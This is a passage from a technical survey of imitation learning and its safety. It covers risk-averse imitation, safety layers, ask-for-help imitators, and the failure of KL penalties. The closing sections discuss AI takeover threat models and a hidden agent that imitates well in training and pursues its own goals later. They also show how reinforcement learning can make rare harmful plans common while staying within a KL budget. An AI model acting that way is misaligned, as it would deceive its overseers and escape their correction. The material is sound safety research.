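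They prove a similar equivalence for demonstrations. SPIN, a method resembling adversarial imitation, treats the expert's text as preferred and the model's own text as dispreferred. A linear version of SPIN has the same expected update as ordinary fine-tuning. The model's own samples cancel out on average because probabilities sum to 1, so any increase comes with an equal decrease elsewhere.

In practice the indirect way did better. Swamy and colleagues started both from the same model and used the same human data, training algorithm and number of steps. GPT-4o judged the results, and the indirect way's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whatever fraction of the data they used. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the sampled summaries made almost no difference, so the advantage did not come from having more samples.

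Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model learns a simple rule, and the later training is limited to policies that are good under simple rules. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked out its best summaries about as well as reward models of equal size to it, which supports this explanation.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when writing a summary is hardly harder than judging one. For two-word summaries, where this is the case, the indirect way gained about one point at most. It gained nothing in another test, where the reward was the word overlap with one particular human summary, because a judge would have to know that summary and could therefore simply write it down. These are good tests, but they concern a single type of task, and Swamy and colleagues present the explanation only as the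 one with the least evidence against it.

This argument is in tension with the need for the class to contain the true reward. A small class of simple rewards needs fewer demonstrations, but it is more likely to leave something out, such as the penalty for crossing the pavement.

### Other players can exploit a perfect copy

All these bounds assume that the environment does not react strategically. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) study games with several players, where the experts play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They measure failure in two ways. The value gap is the return a player loses when everyone follows the learned policies instead of the experts'. The Nash gap is the most any one player could gain by deviating from its learned policy while the others follow theirs.

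The learned policies can match the experts' occupancy measure exactly, which makes the value gap zero, and still have a Nash gap close to the maximum. This is because the occupancy measure determines a policy only in the states the experts visit. A learner that acts alone never enters the other states, so its behaviour there does not affect its return, but in a game an opponent can steer play into them.

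Suppose two experts always stay on a path where player 1 receives a reward of 0 per step. If player 1 left the path, the expert playing as player 2 would immediately force player 1 back, so player 1 has no reason to leave. The recordings therefore never show player 2's response. A copy of player 2 that responds wrongly lets player 1 reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If these rewards start at the third step and γ is 0.9, player 1 gains 8.1. This can happen however many times the two experts are recorded together.

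Bergerault and colleagues prove that exactly matching how often the experts visit each state and take each action there guarantees a Nash gap of zero, if the experts' play visits every state. Matching only the state visits is not enough. In a cooperative example with three states, the learned policies visit every state exactly as often as the experts but take different actions, and earn −1 per step instead of 2/3.

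If each expert's strategy is the best response to *anything* the others might do, the Nash gap for n players is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the copying error, which measures how far the copied action probabilities are from the experts' on the states that the experts visit. With two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.4, and the largest possible gap is 20. Few competitive games have such strategies. In other games, a small change in one player's policy can completely change another player's best response, and the bound needs an extra term for this. Bergerault and colleagues expect rewarding entropy to make best responses change more gradually, which would keep the extra term small.

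## Limiting harmful unseen actions

Bounds on the imitation gap apply to average returns, so a learner can satisfy them and still occasionally take a seriously harmful action. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training the learner to improve on its worst episodes, blocking actions that fail a safety check, and having the learner ask the expert when it is unsure what the expert would do.

### Training against the worst episodes

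Suppose policy A returns 90 in every episode, while policy B returns 100 in 95% of episodes and −100 in the other 5%. Both average 90, but they differ in conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 10%, CVaR is 90 for A and 0 for B, because half of B's worst tenth of episodes return −100 and the other half return 100. Value at risk, a simpler measure, is the return at the edge of the worst tenth. It is 90 for A and 100 for B, so B ranks higher by this measure despite its −100 episodes.

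CVaR also has a form that suits training:

CVaR = max over ν of { ν − E[max(0, ν − G)] / α }

G is the return of an episode. For policy B, the best ν is 100. Returns then fall short of ν by 0.05 × 200 = 10 on average, so the formula gives 100 − 10/0.1 = 0. Using the formula requires only an average over episodes and one extra number, ν, which the program can adjust along with the network's weights.

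*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an equivalent definition of CVaR as the average return after an adversary has changed the probabilities of episodes to make that average as low as possible. At α = 10%, the adversary can make each episode at most ten times as likely. It would raise policy B's disasters from 5% to 50%, which again gives an average of 0. A policy with a good CVaR therefore tolerates some error in the estimated chance of an accident, but not if the accident never happens in the simulator, because the adversary can't raise a probability of zero.

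*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017), short for risk-averse imitation learning, applies this measure to GAIL by adding the CVaR of the learned cost to GAIL's objective, with a weight between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the task. It uses the same demonstrations and the same number of training rounds as GAIL. The table shows the average true return over the worst 10% of episodes.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
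|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL's worst tenth of episodes were better than GAIL's on all five tasks, and better than the expert's on three. But each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the worst tenth is only five. On Walker, one of those three tasks, GAIL's worst tenth were also better than the expert's.

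GAIL's poor result on the Humanoid also conflicts with the 2016 experiments, where GAIL averaged 10,362 with the same 240 demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 61. If the worst tenth of those episodes had averaged 1,299, the standard deviation would have been at least about 3,000. The RAIL comparison may therefore have used an unusually bad run of GAIL.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor tails either. They point out that these tasks are deterministic, so the policy's randomness is the only source of variation. They also think one of RAIL's gradient formulas is wrong and corrected it in their own version.

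The RS-GAIL paper's main objection to RAIL is that it compares the learner's tail cost with the expert's average cost, and so ignores how much risk the expert took. RS-GAIL looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose CVaR is at least as good as the expert's. Its discriminator compares the learner and the expert on a weighted sum of mean cost and CVaR.

Matching the expert's occupancy measure is not enough to match its tail risk. Lacotte and colleagues prove that the gap in CVaR can be at least 1/α times the distance between the two occupancy measures, or ten times at α = 10%. In the two-step task from the introduction, there is a gap even though the distance is zero. The worst half of the expert's episodes, in which it plays B twice, return 0, while the worst half of the coin-tossing learner's episodes average 0.5. The learner would have the worse tail if the two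 swapped policies.

Lacotte and colleagues ran their tests on four tasks with added noise. This table gives the average true return over the worst 30% of episodes, with 95% margins from ten training runs.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 ± 36 | 163 ± 19 | 208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 ± 46 | −1,527 ± 56 | −1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 ± 231 | 5,141 ± 215 | 5,202 ± 222 |
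| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 ± 352 | 6,012 ± 215 | 6,111 ± 202 |

RS-GAIL is clearly ahead of RAIL only on CartPole. Its lead is larger when the researchers average only the ten best of the last 100 policies, but picking those ten requires the true return. All the methods received 100 demonstrations, far more than GAIL usually needs, because only episodes in the tail provide information about it.

A single CVaR still describes only a small part of how returns vary. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, match the whole distribution. They observe that a policy that depends only on the current state often cannot do this, so theirs also depends on the reward collected so far. In the two-step task, such a learner tosses a coin at the first step, then plays A if it has earned 1 and B if it has earned 0. Its returns are then 2 or 0, like the expert's. Lazzati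 and Metelli prove that for any task with finitely many states, some policy of this kind reproduces the expert's return distribution exactly. However, their main algorithms need to know the expert's reward, which most imitation learners do not. Matching the distribution also copies any excessive risk-taking by the expert, whereas RAIL reduces the tail whatever the expert preferred.

Tail risk can also be controlled after training. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a method that keeps CVaR near a chosen target while a system is in use, even if conditions change strategically. They tested it on investment portfolios and on toxic output from language models.

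RAIL and RS-GAIL calculate the tail from the discriminator's scores, which limits what they can prevent. A harmful action that the discriminator scores as harmless doesn't make the tail any worse. The pavement shortcut would even look safer than steering back, because it always returns the car to the road.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A safety layer is a final step in the policy that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, and it does not depend on the discriminator's scores. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) presents a method called FAGIL, which includes a safety layer built for simulated motorway driving.

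The designer first writes down which states are unsafe, such as overlapping with another vehicle or leaving the road. An action counts as safe if the car could still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the other drivers do within the limits of their vehicles. At each step, the program does the following:

1. The policy network proposes an action, here an acceleration along the road and one across it.
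2. The program divides the possible actions into boxes on a grid and looks for boxes in which every action is safe. For each, it checks whether emergency braking or an evasive manoeuvre would still work against the worst the other cars could do.
3. If the proposed action lies in a safe box, the car takes it. Otherwise the layer moves it into the nearest safe box.

The program cannot test every action in a box, so one version of FAGIL tests the centre and bounds how quickly the safety cost can change as the action changes. For example, if the worst-case safety cost is −2 at the centre and rises by at most 4 per unit of change in the action, every action within 0.5 of the centre is safe, because its cost is at most 0, the safety limit.

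The car also stores the last emergency manoeuvre that passed the check and carries it out if no box is safe at the next step. A car that starts with a safe action therefore stays safe for the whole drive, as long as the model of the vehicles is right. This guarantee covers unseen actions as well as demonstrated ones.

Training needs the probability of the action the car finally takes. If the network gives a safe box a probability of 30% and an unsafe box 10%, and the layer moves all actions from the unsafe box into the safe one, the car picks from the safe box 40% of the time. FAGIL calculates these sums exactly, so it can train the policy with the layer in place.

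### Why the layer should be there during training

It would be easier to train an ordinary GAIL policy and add the layer afterwards. The car would be just as safe, but it could end up in states where it never learned what to do. Geiger and Straehle give an example with four states:

- The demonstrator always follows the vehicle in front at a constant speed and distance.
- The learner occasionally accelerates by mistake and gets closer.
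- Its momentum then carries it into an unsafe state, but in training it has learned to recover from there.
- If the layer is added after training, it blocks the move into the unsafe state. The only safe action left is to pull onto the side strip. The learner has never been there and has no data on how to leave, so it stays there for good.

If the mistake has a probability of 0.001 per step, the policy without the layer spends about 3 steps in 1,000 away from the demonstrator's state. With the late layer, the car spends about 5 steps away from it in a 100-step drive and about 368 in a 1,000-step drive, so a drive ten times as long has about 75 times as many steps away from that state.

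This is the same kind of compounding error that affects behaviour cloning, since the layer changes which states the policy meets. Geiger and Straehle prove that if the layer is added only after training, the error can grow with the square of the episode's length, up to its maximum. If the layer is present during training, the error grows only in proportion to the length. The proof assumes that training brings the learner's occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's, and that the layer never changes an action the demonstrator would take.

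The tests of FAGIL used about 1,500 car journeys filmed by drones. GAIL crashed or left the road in 11–13% of test drives, depending on the type of policy network. A version of GAIL with an added penalty for collisions did so in 11–22%. FAGIL had no crashes, and neither did GAIL with a late layer. However, FAGIL imitated the drivers less accurately than GAIL did, and its average distance from the recorded path over four seconds was 26–32% greater. FAGIL was only slightly more accurate than GAIL with the late layer, but four seconds may be too short for a car to get trapped.

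The test was also easier than real traffic, because the other cars replayed their recorded journeys without reacting and the program ignored cars behind the learner. The grid is a more basic limitation, because each added control multiplies the number of boxes. With ten divisions per control, a car with two controls has 100 boxes, but the simulated Humanoid, with 17 controls, would have 10¹⁷. Planning for the worst case can make a car overcautious in situations that human drivers handle well. And the layer blocks only the harms that the designer listed, so it would keep the car off the pavement only if the pavement was marked as unsafe.

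### Asking when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, describes an imitator that needs no list of harms. This imitator, discussed in the introduction, acts only to the extent that its plausible models of the demonstrator agree, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to take over. It hands over control where it has little data, whereas a learner with an exploration bonus is rewarded for going there.

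Each model starts with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the program multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that action. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the one in CVaR.) With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and an α of 0.05, the first three models are plausible. The fourth is not, because its weight is less than 0.05 times the combined weight of all four, which is 1.

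In the toy restaurant recommendation task, each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A model gives each of three clients a probability of "yes" for each feature, and every probability is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Each model therefore has 12 probabilities, which makes 3¹², or about 531,000, possible models.

After 1,000 steps of one run, the plausible models assigned probabilities between 0.111 and 0.444 to one recommendation for the second client. The true probability was 0.222, and the imitator used the lowest value, 0.111. The lowest values for all 16 possible recommendations add up to 0.37, so the imitator would ask the demonstrator with the remaining probability, 0.63.

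It asked fewer questions as it learned, averaging about 487 per run, or 1.5% of steps. Only three-eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked at about 4% of the steps that required a real decision. Clients in this task quit if their recommendations clearly stop following the pattern they want, and none quit.

The central guarantee is that the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore gets a probability of zero. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α divided by its prior weight. With equal prior weights and the α of 10⁻¹⁴ used in the toy task, this bound is about 5 in a billion.

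Cohen and colleagues also prove that any event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, although the bound tightens slowly. Unlike most theory of imitation, this doesn't require an environment that can be restarted after a mistake. It does require the following:

- One of the models must match the demonstrator exactly.
- The designer must choose an α well below that model's prior weight, which is usually unknown.
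- An action must have the same effect whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

A further theorem limits how often the imitator asks questions by showing that the cubes of its asking probabilities have a finite expected sum. The total number of questions can still be infinite. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, for example, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop. For the toy task, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help explain the 487 questions observed.

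The larger obstacle is that this method takes too much computation for anyone to run with a realistic set of models, and an approximation might leave out the model that would have ruled out a harmful action. The method also needs an available demonstrator who knows what to do in unfamiliar situations.

### When staying close to an imitator isn't enough

Developers of language models often use a safeguard that takes less compute, a KL penalty like RAL's, which keeps the trained model close to a base model that has learned to imitate human text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail, because a model that stays close to an imitator may not stay close to the people it imitates.

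Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1% because the data don't rule it out. The base model is still a good model of the person, with a KL divergence of only 0.01. A trained policy that also takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the person.

Reinforcement learning can also make the action much more common. A policy that always takes it incurs a one-off KL penalty of log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If the base model then assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing, continuing it adds almost no further penalty.

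The main theorem applies this to an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and favours short programs. Each such model has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward. The twin's program needs extra code to describe the event and the goal. If that takes 20 bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight, and it keeps that share until the event because earlier data fit both models equally well. A policy that pursues the reward after the event therefore has a divergence of at most about 14 nats from the imitator, however long it continues. That is less than the 100 nats that a penalty tolerating 0.01 nats per token would allow over 10,000 tokens.

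More demonstrations do little to limit harmful unseen actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that as demonstrations accumulate, it becomes harder to find a simple event that has never happened, but only extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The teacher's total divergence from the base model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns, and later ones added little. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent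 only some of the time.

Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence rarer, and with 20 nats they made it more common. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether policies with nearly the highest possible reward are usually simple. The small penalty for silence may also have a more ordinary explanation. Text often repeats itself, so after several empty turns, expecting another may be a correct prediction about human text. That would not explain why the penalty was also small for the first few empty turns.

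Switching to another measure of distance does not obviously help. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting the total variation distance would be worse, because only the actions with the highest reward would become more likely, even if the base model perfectly copied the trusted person. They recommend keeping the KL penalty but measuring it from the imitator that asks for help. This penalty is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator, provided the true model remains plausible. In the restaurant example, a policy that always made the same recommendation would have a divergence of 2.2 nats from the imitator and 1.5 from the demonstrator. The penalty may sometimes leave no permitted action, and the policy would then have to ask for help.

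This caution also rules out good methods that the demonstrator would never have thought of. A person can reward a system for finding a cure for malaria without being able to demonstrate any of the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach limits how far a system can surpass people.

A discriminator might avoid part of the problem because it compares the policy with real demonstrations instead of a model of them, although this is an inference they didn't test. Once the silent teacher became common in training, the discriminator could learn that no real teacher behaves like that and lower the reward for it. In a situation that no demonstration covers, though, the discriminator has to extrapolate just as the base model does.

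### Are imitators existentially safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced program trained by supervised learning to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. Training pushes the program towards being indistinguishable from a person, and a program that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation.

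They reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve some part of the program pursuing its own goals.

| Argument that imitators are dangerous | Reply |
|---|---|
| A part that directs the program's attention seizes resources to improve its predictions | Its choices have only ever affected the computation, so it has no reason to model effects on the world |
| The program believes that intelligent beings generated its data, and copies mistakes they planted to gain control | The same data have a simpler explanation without those beings |
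| "Do this optimally" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would" | The data show the difference between human and optimal planning |
| The program continues a story in which an AI takes over | It writes what a human author would write, and human authors have no working plan |
| Imitating human reasoning requires a planner, which then pursues its own ends | The planner produces a plan, but nothing carries it out |
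| A hidden agent imitates well during training and pursues its own goals later | It is unlikely to form the necessary beliefs, and training would wear it away because it adds nothing to accuracy |

The replies depend on the imitation being good in the situations that matter. This is consistent with the 2024 paper, where even an ideal imitator gives some probability to things its demonstrator would never do. An imitator that gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a million will rarely carry it out. The danger in that paper comes from reinforcement learning, which can find such a plan and make it common.

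Adversarial imitation uses reinforcement learning too. Cohen and Hutter make their case for supervised learners only, so what follows about adversarial training is inference.

GAIL's objective is also lowest when the learner is indistinguishable from the expert, and its discriminator can learn the difference between human and optimal planning. This does not hold when researchers freeze a reward learned by a method such as AIRL and train a new policy to maximise it, because that policy is meant to find the best way to earn the reward, whether or not a person would act that way.

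The reply about attention applies poorly to GAIL. It assumes that the program's internal choices have no visible effects on the world before the prediction is finished, and that nothing after the prediction matters to training. GAIL's learner affects its environment at every step, and training strengthens actions because of what happens later. The car learned to steer back onto the road this way, but training would also strengthen a harmful action that led to high scores.

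Cohen and Hutter's replies to the argument about a hidden agent are also weaker for GAIL. They point out that the paper behind this argument, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, takes its examples from policy-gradient reinforcement learning, not imitation, but GAIL trains its policy with policy-gradient reinforcement learning too. They also argue that supervised training would gradually remove a planner whose only job is to approve an imitation. In GAIL, planning can earn more reward, so training may strengthen it instead.

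The argument that a takeover would be easy to recognise is less reassuring in adversarial imitation learning, because training corrects a score that is too high only after the learner has exploited it, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

How much of the safety case still holds probably depends on the details of training. RAL rewards its generator for a single response, which encourages less long-term planning than training a robot on long episodes does. Adding a task reward or a curiosity reward weakens the safety case, because the agent is no longer trained only to copy the expert. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without burdening imitators. A rule based on the training objective would classify GAIL as an imitator, but one based on the training method could classify it as a long-term planning agent.
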